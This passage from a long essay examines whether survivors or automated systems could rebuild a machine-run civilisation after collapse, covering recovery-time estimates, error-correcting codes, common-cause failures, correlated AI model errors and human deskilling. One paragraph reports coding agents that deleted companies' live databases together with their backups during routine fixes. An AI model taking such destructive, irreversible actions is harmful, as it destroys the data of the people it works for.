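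This is not a good way to count steps, because GDP is not a probability and so the exponent isn't a count of anything in particular. The steps also help cause one another. In the growth theory that Naudé draws on, larger populations have more ideas, faster progress makes education worthwhile, and parents who pay for education have fewer children. Six independent steps with even odds each would all succeed about 1.6% of the time, but if the first usually led to the rest, the odds of all six succeeding would be close to even. Naudé's list is a reasonable inventory of what industry needed, but it is hardly evidence of how improbable industry was.

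### What survivors would have to work with

Survivors would know a great deal that no earlier society knew, so they would not be repeating history from the beginning. Several readers of Rodriguez's post thought this knowledge mattered more than anything else. One argued that invention was slow in the past mostly because rulers didn't think it worth funding, and that a ruler who knew cannons and aircraft were possible would fund it.

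Many of the instructions would survive too. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and Rodriguez counts roughly 700,000 in countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally. About 80,000 are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and have very dry regions, and books in a dry climate can last for centuries.

The ruins would supply refined metal, along with tools that are very hard to make from scratch. The first precise metal screws took two or three centuries of gradual improvement, but someone who salvaged one good long screw could use it to cut many more. In the 1980s a machinist built a metalworking shop out of clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. During the Bosnian war, civilians made floating generators from car alternators.

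Fuel would be more of a problem, because earlier generations burned the coal that was easiest to reach. Rodriguez thinks enough remains. She cites North Antelope Rochelle, an open-cast mine in the United States that produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice what Great Britain produced in 1850. The comparison overstates a little what survivors could mine, since the mine reached that output with enormous modern machines and might be exhausted by the time of a later collapse. Survivors could make charcoal where they had enough forest. Most of the easily reached volcanic sulphur is also gone, so they would have to extract sulphur from pyrite, which takes more chemistry.

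More expensive fuel and minerals might keep a society poor, not just slow its recovery. One reader of Rodriguez's post pointed out that if the economy grew no faster than the population, people would be no richer on average, because the extra food would go to feeding extra people. Societies before the industrial revolution were mostly stuck in this way, and a society with worse coal and ore might find it harder to escape.

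People can also lose skills even when they can still see examples of the work. Islanders in part of Vanuatu forgot how to build seaworthy canoes. Europeans could look at the Pantheon in Rome for well over a thousand years, but Rodriguez notes that they mostly lost the ability to build in concrete until 1824. Books help preserve skills, but much of medicine and engineering is tacit knowledge.

The obstacle to rebuilding that most worries Rodriguez is the climate. She drafted the post between October 2019 and April 2020 and published it more than two years later, warning that it was outdated and probably wrong in places. By then she thought lasting stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers. Temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

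Nearly all of this work is about the collapse of a civilisation like ours. A machine-run world would leave behind more metal and more robots to take apart, but perhaps few paper manuals, because the machines would have no use for them.

### How long rebuilding might take

Rodriguez assumed that survivors could return to farming within years if the climate was suitable, so she concentrated on how long an industrial revolution would then take. Her best guess was 10,000 years on average if history ran again. She also tried 90,000 years, in case Britain had been very lucky to industrialise when it did. She then estimated how much each difference between the survivors' circumstances and the original ones would speed up or slow down the process.

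| What would be different | Slowest case | Fastest case |
|---|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover goods | 0.5× | 1.5× |
| Books and other knowledge | 1.1× | 2× |
| Population growth | 1.1× | 3× |
| Institutions and values | 5× | 10× |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9× | 1× |
| All multiplied together | 2.7× | 90× |

Dividing 10,000 years by these totals gives about 100 to 3,700 years, and dividing 90,000 years gives about 1,000 to 33,000. Most of the speed-up comes from the row for institutions and values, which Rodriguez called very speculative. Without that row, the totals range from 0.54 to 9 and the best guess from about 1,100 to 18,000 years, so survivors might take longer than people did the first time.

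Rodriguez also estimated the chance that people would recover at all at between 97% and 99.99%. This assumes a natural extinction risk of one in 870,000 a year, based on how long the genus *Homo* has lasted. With a risk of one in 14,000 a year, close to the highest that the record of our own species allows, the range is 32% to 99%.

These calculations assume that recovery has a fixed chance of happening each year, so people eventually succeed unless a natural disaster kills them first. This assumption rules out permanent stagnation, which Jebari's argument should make us worry about. The calculations also stop at an industrial revolution, which is a long way short of a chip factory.

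Jehn used different evidence to estimate that going from hunting and gathering to a modern economy takes about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. The first stage, the shift to farming, took around 2,000 years in the Near East. The second, from early farming to a complex pre-industrial state, typically took about 2,500 years in a set of 23 regional histories. Jehn allows 500 years for the last stage because the share of Europeans working in farming began to fall around 1500.

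These times come from societies that succeeded under good conditions, so they are weak evidence of how often societies succeed. Jehn is fairly confident that survivors would get back to a pre-industrial level and quite uncertain about anything further. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years, but it could buy machines and learn from countries that were already industrial. Survivors of a global collapse would still have books, but they would have nobody to buy the machines from.

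Readers of Rodriguez's post were often more optimistic. One guessed 200 years, with 100 to reach something like ancient Athens and another 100 to industrialise with the help of old diagrams. Another thought that after most collapses people would be well into twentieth-century technology within ten years, assuming billions survived. The guesses differ by a factor of thousands, partly because people assume different disasters and partly because they mean different things by recovery. It can mean keeping salvaged tractors running or making new ones, which is much harder.

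### How few people would be enough

A surprisingly small population can avoid dying out from inbreeding. In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed a rule of thumb that a population needs 50 breeding adults to avoid serious inbreeding in the short run and 500 to keep enough genetic variety to adapt over the long run. Estimates for humans in particular come from people planning voyages to other stars. Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi calculated in 2018 that 98 people would be enough if they followed strict rules about who had children with whom. In 2014 the anthropologist Cameron Smith had recommended at least 14,000, and about 40,000 to allow for a disaster on the way.

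A catastrophe that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000, far more than any of these figures. *Civilisation resilience*, a guide from the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, reports that Rodriguez put the chance of eventual recovery at roughly 90 to 97%, even after a nuclear war and nuclear winter that killed between 90% and 99.99% of humanity. One reason is that survivors would live in many separate groups, so some would probably keep going where others failed.

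But the same scattering makes it harder to keep skills. Most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher, but in a large population a few surpass the teacher and others learn from them. A small group may have no such pupil, so the skill declines a little with every generation. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made this argument about Tasmania, and Rodriguez expects tacit knowledge to decline in the same way while the population is small.

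An industrial economy also needs enough people who are free from farm work. With the methods of the British agricultural revolution, one farm worker can feed five others, so a district with 6,000 workers could release 5,000 of them for mining, metalwork, teaching and other work. That might be enough to support a good foundry. Cotra estimates that tens of millions of people now sustain the world's AI systems, so a population could be large enough to survive indefinitely and still be thousands of times too small to rebuild a machine-run world. It would have to grow first, which would take centuries even if everything went well. A group of 10,000 that doubled every 25 years would need about 300 years to reach 40 million.

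### What refuges and records would add

A refuge (a stocked and isolated shelter that people occupy before a disaster) could ensure that some survivors had the skills needed to rebuild. Robin Hanson argued in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2008) that a refuge for about a hundred people might be enough to prevent extinction. He suggested filling one or two refuges with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, because survivors would need their skills first. Rebuilding the machines would also require engineers and teachers, and probably a much larger refuge.

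Nick Beckstead was more doubtful in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015), because submarines, existing bunkers and remote communities already provide some of the same protection. A new refuge would make the difference only in a disaster that killed everyone in those places but not the people in the refuge. That seems right about survival, but the objection is weaker if the purpose is to preserve skills, because most remote communities and submarine crews lack the full range that industry needs.

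Storing knowledge is cheaper than sheltering people. Rodriguez retells a story from Ord's *The Precipice* about James Conant, Harvard's president, who had watched the first atomic test. After the war, Conant asked the university's chief librarian about microfilming the record of civilisation and burying ten copies around the country. The librarian's plan covered 500,000 volumes, or 250 million pages. They dropped it, partly because they feared causing a panic and partly because they thought the libraries of small university towns would survive anyway.

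Modern resources for rebuilding a civilisation include Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding technology from scratch, and the seed vault on Svalbard, which holds more than a million samples. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) calls such resources recovery kits. It points out that a kit is useful only to people who can find it and work out what it means, and that someone can know what a bicycle is without being able to ride one. Researchers have studied a related problem with nuclear waste, where warnings have to make sense to readers thousands of years from now. Teaching each generation to use the kit would solve much of the problem, but it would require keeping people who can teach.

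### When collapse happens more than once

A civilisation that has rebuilt itself can collapse again, and the next attempt might be harder. *Two tools for rethinking existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers calculators for the chance that humanity eventually spreads to other stars, however many times civilisation collapses first. In the model, civilisation moves between a few states, including pre-industrial, industrial and a "time of perils" in which people can make weapons that could destroy civilisation. Users choose the probability of each move.

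In the simplest version every attempt has the same prospects. Let s be the chance that a civilisation in the time of perils succeeds without collapsing first, c the chance that it collapses but leaves survivors, and r the chance that they rebuild. The total chance of success is then

P = s + c × r × P, so P = s / (1 − c × r).

If s and c are both 0.4 and r is 0.9, P is about 0.63. Just after a collapse it is 0.9 times that, or 0.56, so a collapse lowers the chance only a little. In another version, the odds get worse with each attempt because every civilisation uses up the best remaining resources. If s halves each time while c and r stay the same, the chance just after the first collapse is only 0.22.

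The full calculator has around 65 inputs, which its author says are guesses. The results below come from two sets of input values that the author chose and one from David Denkenberger, who co-founded an organisation that studies how to feed people after a catastrophe.

| Whose guesses | Chance of success now | After a fall to a pre-industrial level | After a fall to an early industrial level |
|---|---|---|---|
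| Author, pessimistic | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Denkenberger | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Author, optimistic | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

On these guesses, a world whose survivors have fallen to a pre-industrial level keeps between a little over half and about five-sixths of its earlier chance, whereas extinction would leave it none. The pessimistic guesses are closer to the author's view. If depletion is the main problem, leaving fuel and ore for later attempts may matter more than helping the first survivors rebuild faster.

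Blanco and colleagues simulated ten possible futures, each over 1,000 years. In their model, a civilisation uses up a stock of resources at a steady rate and collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. It stays inactive for a fixed time (the recovery delay), then regains part of its original stock (the recovery fraction). Its duty cycle is the share of the 1,000 years in which it is active.

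The future with the lowest duty cycle is called Living with the Land. It starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so they last 240 years. After a delay of 100 years, each recovery restores 10% of the original resources, or 60 units, which last 24 years. Six recoveries bring the total to 384 active years, which matches the 38% average that Blanco and colleagues report for 200 runs. Two other futures never run short and are active the whole time, and a third is active about 99% of the time.

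The recovery fraction and the rate of use generally mattered most. By the model's equations, halving the delay in Living with the Land would raise its duty cycle to 48%, while raising the recovery fraction from 10% to 35% would raise it to about 58%. Blanco and colleagues conclude that saving resources may do at least as much to prevent collapse as reducing the risk of disasters.

They chose the numbers to fit the story of each future and say they did not get them from observation. The model also leaves out how surviving technology affects recovery, which matters most here. The amount that survives a collapse has almost no effect on the results, because nothing else in the equations depends on it. A society that loses four-fifths of its technology recovers on schedule, and no delay in the ten futures averages more than a century, which is about the shortest time Rodriguez thought possible.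 With a delay of 1,000 years, Living with the Land would be active for its first 240 years and inactive for the rest of the simulation.

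## How reliable automated backups are

Survivors of a collapse might need centuries to rebuild industry, while a company can often restore a lost server from a copy within minutes. If machines could restore a whole machine-run world that easily, a planner would have little reason to keep people as a backup. The 2011 commenter guessed that rival backup systems would have been tested less than humans, but the theory behind those systems is more than seventy years old and predicts very high reliability.

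### Copies, votes and codes

Computer memory sometimes develops errors, for example when a cosmic ray flips a stored 1 to a 0. The simplest protection is redundancy: keeping several copies and trusting the majority. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two out of three are wrong is about 3 in a million. With five copies, the chance that the majority is wrong falls to about 1 in 100 million, and each additional pair of copies cuts it by a factor of nearly 300.

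Error-correcting codes do the same job with less storage. In 1950 Richard Hamming showed how to protect four bits by adding three check bits, each of which records whether a certain group of the data bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. If one of the seven bits flips, the combination of checks that no longer match shows which one it was. Keeping three full copies would take twelve bits. Claude Shannon had proved in 1948 that, for long messages, adding a fixed proportion of extra bits can make errors as rare as anyone likes. If one bit in a hundred flips at random, about 9% extra is enough in principle.

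Computing reliably is harder than storing data reliably, because a wrong result at one step becomes the input to the next. In lectures in 1952, John von Neumann proposed running each step several times on separate hardware and passing on the most common result. The parts that pick the most common result can fail too, so he duplicated those as well. The scheme works as long as the individual parts are fairly reliable.

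The extra work needed for reliability grows slowly as a computation gets longer. A computation with w steps has w chances to go wrong, so each step has to become about w times more reliable. Reliability improves exponentially with the number of copies, so the number of copies has to grow with the logarithm of w. The total work therefore grows in proportion to w log w, as the computer scientist Nicholas Pippenger explained in a 1990 review. If parts fail once in 1,000 tries, five copies keep the chance of any error in a million steps to about 1%, and a trillion steps need eleven copies.

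### A backup for millions of years

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, applies these methods to a whole civilisation. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that an institution run by such AI could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

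A written constitution can't cover questions that its founders never considered, so the institution would store whole minds, which might be digital copies of human brains or AIs that had spent a long time learning exactly what the founders meant. When a hard case came up, the institution would start a fresh copy of the stored mind and ask it. Error correction would keep the original unchanged, and copies in many places would protect against its loss in a fire or earthquake.

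The institution could spread its software, its AI workers and the resources it needs for recovery across the Earth in the same way. After a local disaster, the surviving sites would replace what was lost, so only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could destroy everything. Natural catastrophes on that scale are rare. Toby Ord put the natural risk of human extinction or permanent collapse at about 1 in 10,000 per century, and machines would avoid much of that risk, partly because they can't catch biological diseases. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions endanger people mainly because dust blocks the sunlight that crops need. Machines with nuclear power or enough stored energy could also wait for the dust to settle.

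Intelligent enemies are a bigger problem. Forethought deals with them by assuming that the institution already dominates the world militarily and economically, with loyal AIs that far outnumber everyone else. The three writers consider the arguments about storing information and surviving disruption solid. They are less sure that an AI's goals would stay fixed as it kept learning. Their main doubt about defence is cybersecurity, because a single hack might do worldwide damage where power is very centralised. They claim only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone will build one.

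A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how much extra storage all this would take. Finnveden calculated how many copies would be needed to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years, assuming ordinary computer memory's error rate of about 1.5 flips per 100 billion bits per day. With a single copy, each bit would have a 0.4% chance of never flipping. With three copies of each bit and a daily majority vote, the petabyte would still accumulate a million or more errors. With five copies, the chance that every bit survived would be about 99.99%.

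Protecting against larger accidents requires copies at separate sites. Finnveden supposed that each of five sites had a 0.1% chance of losing its copy each day, and that the institution replaced lost copies within a day. The chance of losing all five on the same day would then be 0.001⁵, or one in a quadrillion, which gives a 99.96% chance that it never happens in a billion years. Keeping five copies at each of the five sites takes 25 times the original storage. The same reader wondered whether a civilisation that gave up 96% of its storage could compete with its rivals. The reply was that only a few crucial files would need this much protection, such as the minds of the main decision-makers.

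A more serious objection was that all the AIs could share a flaw in their reasoning. One reader of *AGI and Lock-in* imagined a civilisation devoted to producing as much pleasure as possible, in which an AI discovers a design that seems to produce twice as much from the same resources. The argument for the design is wrong, but every AI has the flaw that makes it persuasive. A vote would not help because all the voters would make the same mistake, and error correction would preserve the flaw along with everything else.

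The reply broadly accepted this. It suggested repeating important reasoning under many different conditions and asking many people and AIs to review it, which would bring people back into the loop. An institution that cared only about stability could also forbid its AIs to do philosophy, though the reply called this a bad idea. The reader thought that what would be lost by achieving stability mattered more than whether it was feasible, since the only method that worked might sacrifice 99% of the universe's potential value.

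### When copies fail together

Multiplying small probabilities together like this is valid only if the failures are independent. Forethought acknowledges that independence is a fair assumption for tiny hardware errors but not for larger events, such as a meteorite hitting a computer, and relies on separate sites to deal with those. But separate sites help only when the cause is local, and a faulty update can reach every site on Earth in a second.

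Suppose an archive has three copies, each with a 1% chance of loss in any year, and its keepers replace lost copies every January. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three in one year is 0.01³, or one in a million. Now suppose that 5% of losses come from causes that destroy every copy at once. Each copy still has a 1% chance of loss, but the chance of losing the whole archive is 5 in 10,000, which is 500 times higher, and adding a fourth copy would barely reduce it.

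Engineers call this the beta-factor model. Karl Fleming, who worked on the safety of nuclear reactors, introduced it in the 1970s. If p is each copy's chance of failing, n is the number of copies and β is the share of failures that strike all of them, the chance of losing everything is about

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

| Copies | Yearly chance of total loss if all failures are independent | If 0.5% are shared | If 5% are shared |
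|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 19,600 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

Extra copies shrink only the second term, so the first soon accounts for nearly all of the risk. Over a thousand years, the three-copy archive has about a 39% chance of total loss if 5% of failures are shared, compared with 0.1% if none are. The 5% is an illustration, but it falls within the 1% to 10% range that analysts of nuclear plants often use for equipment such as pumps and emergency generators.

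Finnveden's billion-year calculation holds only if almost no losses have a shared cause. For the five sites to have a 99% chance of lasting that long, at most about one loss in 36 billion can come from a cause that hits all of them. The calculation also depends on somebody or something noticing losses quickly. If the institution checked its copies every 30 days instead of every day, it should expect to lose all five about 275 times in a billion years.

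A careful institution could lower β by updating one site at a time and checking for problems before updating the next. CrowdStrike began releasing its configuration files in stages after a faulty one crashed millions of computers. But a staged release catches only flaws that appear soon after installation. Many older systems count the seconds since the start of 1970 in a 32-bit number, which will overflow on 19 January 2038. Any systems still unrepaired will go wrong at the same second, wherever and whenever they were installed.

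Testing alone can't show that β is small enough. Butler and Finelli argued in a paper for NASA, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when a system must almost never fail. Being 95% confident that an archive loses everything less than once in a million years would require about three million years of operation without a total loss. Running a thousand archives at once would shorten the wait to three thousand years, as long as the archives were independent.

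### Programs written separately

Identical software can fail everywhere at once, so an obvious remedy is to give each backup different software. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system acts on the majority's answer. Airbus used a two-program version in the A310's flap controls, and Sweden's railways used one for signals. Engineers commonly assumed that programs written by separate teams would fail independently.

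Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random cases, alongside a trusted reference version. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time.

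Two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as if they had failed independently. In two of those cases, eight programs failed at once. Often the programmers had misunderstood the same thing. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer remembered only one of the two. About half of the faults involved at least two programs, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all involved programs from both universities.

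Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* provides some evidence for N-version programming. Researchers built twenty versions of another program and found 61 faults, of which fewer than 12% were related. Proper testing would easily have caught most of the related ones. The two difficult ones both came from ambiguities in the specification, and hiring more teams does little to protect against such faults because all the teams work from the same specification.

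AI has made the experiment easier to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the missile specification to coding agents built on 23 different models and kept 48 of the resulting programs, written in three programming languages. More than half never failed in a million cases. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 115 cases, but this happened in 429. Many agents had made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

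Voting still reduced failures. In a million cases, single programs failed 387 times on average and groups of three failed 131 times, while more than two-thirds of the groups never failed. Ron and colleagues conclude that the method is useful, which seems fair. But if the failures had been independent, an average group would have failed only about 0.3 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times, so voting removed the failures peculiar to one program and left the shared ones, as the beta-factor model predicts.

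### Models that make the same mistakes

A machine-run world would need AI models to handle situations that no program anticipated, and models from different companies share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and the other with 71. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random choice would have given 33%. Models from the same company shared more wrong answers than others did. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

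AI progress may therefore reduce the number of errors while increasing the share that models have in common. A backup's reliability depends on the product βp, which can still fall if p falls faster than β rises.

Measuring how often pairs of models fail together can also lead to underestimating how often all of them fail at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave the same 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems (5.2%), so no method of choosing among their answers could have been right on those problems. A calculation from the pairwise failures predicted only 2.3%. Chen attributes the excess to a common component that no statistic about pairs can reveal, much like the first term of the beta-factor model. However, 17 problems is a small number, and an error in the marking key would look the same as a shared failure.

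Adding more models has little effect once their errors are strongly correlated. If n estimates have errors with a correlation of r, their average is only as good as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. For *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), researchers asked small models for rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.59 between different models. Thirty of them were worth about 1.65 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be worth only 1.7.

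A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority often chose a wrong answer anyway. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues found a modest benefit from voting among programs written by twelve models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the gain was under 30% of what independent failures would have allowed.

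Researchers choose test questions hard enough for models to get some of them wrong, so these error rates are a poor guide to routine jobs such as copying a file. They are more relevant to a major setback, where the machines would probably face something new. Buying models from several suppliers would help somewhat, but much less than you would expect from the number of suppliers.

### Data lost and rescued

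Backups can all fail at once, as the shipping company Maersk found in 2017. It had about 150 servers recording who could use its network, and they constantly copied changes to each other so that any of them could replace the rest. Maersk had planned on the assumption that they would never all fail together. On 27 June, malicious software called NotPetya spread through the company and wiped them.

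One server in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the server's data to Britain, and nobody in that office had a British visa. So an employee flew to Nigeria and handed the hard drive to a colleague, who took it to London, as Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018. Maersk then reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days.

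Copies that update each other protect well against broken hardware, but they also pass on deletions and malicious software. A disconnected copy avoids this, but it is out of date and may have stopped working without anyone noticing. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, deleted part of a live database by mistake, and staff then found that none of their five backup and replication methods was working properly. One had been failing because two versions of a program did not match, and the email system had rejected the warnings. GitLab recovered with a copy that an engineer happened to have made six hours earlier.

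AI agents can now make this kind of mistake quickly. In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database while trying to fix a problem in a test system. The hosting company, Railway, kept PocketOS's backups in the same storage volume as the data, so one command deleted both. Earlier that year another agent destroyed the servers of an online course platform run by Alexey Grigorev, along with the automatic snapshots of its database. Railway and AWS later restored the data from copies that the agents could not delete.

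A machine-run world could keep copies like that on purpose, which probably takes fewer resources than any other way to lower β. But if nothing can touch a copy, it can't be tested or refreshed. Any system with enough access to do those jobs can also damage the copy, so the keepers would have to give different systems access to different copies and make sure those systems did not share a flaw.

### Proving that software is correct

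The builders of a backup could try to remove the flaws in its software instead of diversifying it. In formal verification, somebody writes a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification on every possible input, and a computer checks each step. If a program had no flaws, identical copies of it would have no shared flaws. Diversity would then be a disadvantage, because every extra version would need its own proof.

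Formal verification used to be far too expensive for most software. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). In May 2026, Yao's *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* still described verified code as too costly for most production use.

Language models may lower the cost. Yao notes that recent models can speed up the work, and that new benchmarks measure how well models turn a specification into code with a machine-checked proof that the code is correct.

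Proof partly solves the problem that Butler and Finelli raised, because it covers cases that nobody could test in a million years. But a proof often covers only one property of a program, and proving that a program cannot crash with a memory error doesn't prove that it will restore the system. NotPetya spread partly through a memory flaw in Windows, which a proof could have ruled out. It also spread using passwords collected from infected machines, and the software that accepted those passwords was working as designed. The storage system that deleted PocketOS's data at the agent's command was also working as designed.

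A proof is also only as good as its specification, and specification mistakes are among the flaws that separate programs most often share. Large AI models are harder still to verify, because nobody can specify exactly what good judgement is in an unforeseen situation. A proof could still guarantee limits on what a model can do, for instance that no command from it can delete the last copy of anything.

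If proofs eliminated nine-tenths of the shared failures in the three-copy archive, the yearly chance of losing everything would fall from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 20,000. That would be well worth the effort, but the chance would still be about fifty times as high as it would be if the copies failed independently.

### From stored data to working industry

An archive that perfectly preserved the plans of a chip factory would be useless if nothing was left to build one. The stored data also depends on the industry it is supposed to restore, because error correction can't save a hard drive that has lost its magnetism. Finnveden's calculation therefore assumes a working civilisation that supplies electricity and new hardware.

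Some media need much less attention. In 2020 the software company GitHub stored 21 terabytes of open-source code in a disused coal mine on Svalbard, on film that its makers expect to last a thousand years. Most of the code is recorded as a dense pattern of dots, so reading it requires a scanner and a computer. A robot with its own power supply could read it if the robot had also survived.

Backing up factories is also much more expensive than backing up files, because a second chip industry costs about as much as the first. The recovery resources that Forethought would spread around the world have to include mines, power stations and toolmakers if each region is to recover without the others. In effect, each region would need its own self-sufficient AI. Sealed stores of spare chips and motors might be enough for a restart, but not for rebuilding that took longer than the spares lasted.

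Engineers test recovery, but only for parts of systems. Since 2006, Google has run exercises in which teams disable some of the company's own systems, and Netflix built Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down its servers at random. Grid operators test black starts on particular plants. These tests find faults, but they all happen while the surrounding economy is working normally.

Maersk's ten-day recovery is closer to a whole-system test, and it depended heavily on people. Hundreds of staff and contractors worked around the clock in an English office, and they could still buy new laptops, telephone each other and catch flights. Nobody has shut down all the machines in an economy, or even in one industrial region, and left other machines to restart them without human help.

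A smaller trial is possible with existing equipment. Engineers could give an isolated site its own generators, spare parts, repair robots and locally stored models, then cut it off and break something without warning its designers. A machine-run world could run trials like that every week at thousands of sites, so it might build a very good record of restarting within a few years. Rebuilding can't be tested until machines can make all of their own parts.

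## How reliable people are as a backup

The 2011 commenter guessed that people had a better test record than other backups. Engineers' success in restarting Spain's grid partly supports that guess, but those engineers worked with the grid every day. In a machine-run world, machines would do the daily work, and the people in reserve might wait years between faults. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms and aircraft cockpits, that such long waits leave people poorly prepared.

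### Less practice and a late takeover

Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, which tends to include the rare and awkward cases. People used to prepare for those cases by doing the routine work, so automation also takes away their training for the hardest part of the job.

An experienced operator brings a plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the output swing above and below the target. This skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automatic system may handle the controls like a beginner. That operator will also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction.

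People who suddenly take over an automated plant also know too little about what it is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An automatic controller can also mask a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so people discover the fault late.

Asking people to watch more closely doesn't help much, because even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't guarantee that they pay attention, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

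At one automated plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much people value their skills. Running the process by hand must also have given the operators good practice.

Part of the argument applies more to rescuing a running system than to restarting a stopped one. A pilot whose autopilot fails has seconds or minutes to respond, whereas people restarting a power station usually have time to read the manual. The loss of skill is harder to avoid. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills. A human backup needed for centuries would consist almost entirely of those later generations.

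### Doctors, programmers and pilots

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics began using AI to point out adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). When the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were about 31% lower after the introduction.

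AI may not have caused all of this. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been seeing different patients or working faster, and the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone.

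These doctors had been practising for nearly 28 years on average and still did almost half their examinations without AI, so they are very unlikely to have forgotten how in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to help become less motivated and focused without it. If so, the doctors might recover quickly once the AI was permanently removed, but nobody tested that. The result is better evidence of how attentive people are on an ordinary working day than of how they would perform in an emergency, when they would know they were on their own.

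A reserve also has to train new members, and AI can hinder learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant on two tasks that required an unfamiliar software library. They had up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

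The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because people without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. This is worrying because a human backup's main job is to find out what has gone wrong. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Four people who left all the coding to it scored 39% on average, while seven who asked it only about concepts scored 65%. But participants chose how to use it, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions.

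Other experiments have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a trial with about a thousand high-school students. A plain GPT-4 tutor raised their scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered their scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions did no detectable harm. In another trial, students who had used an AI assistant did better on a test without it, and most of the gain lasted at least a week.

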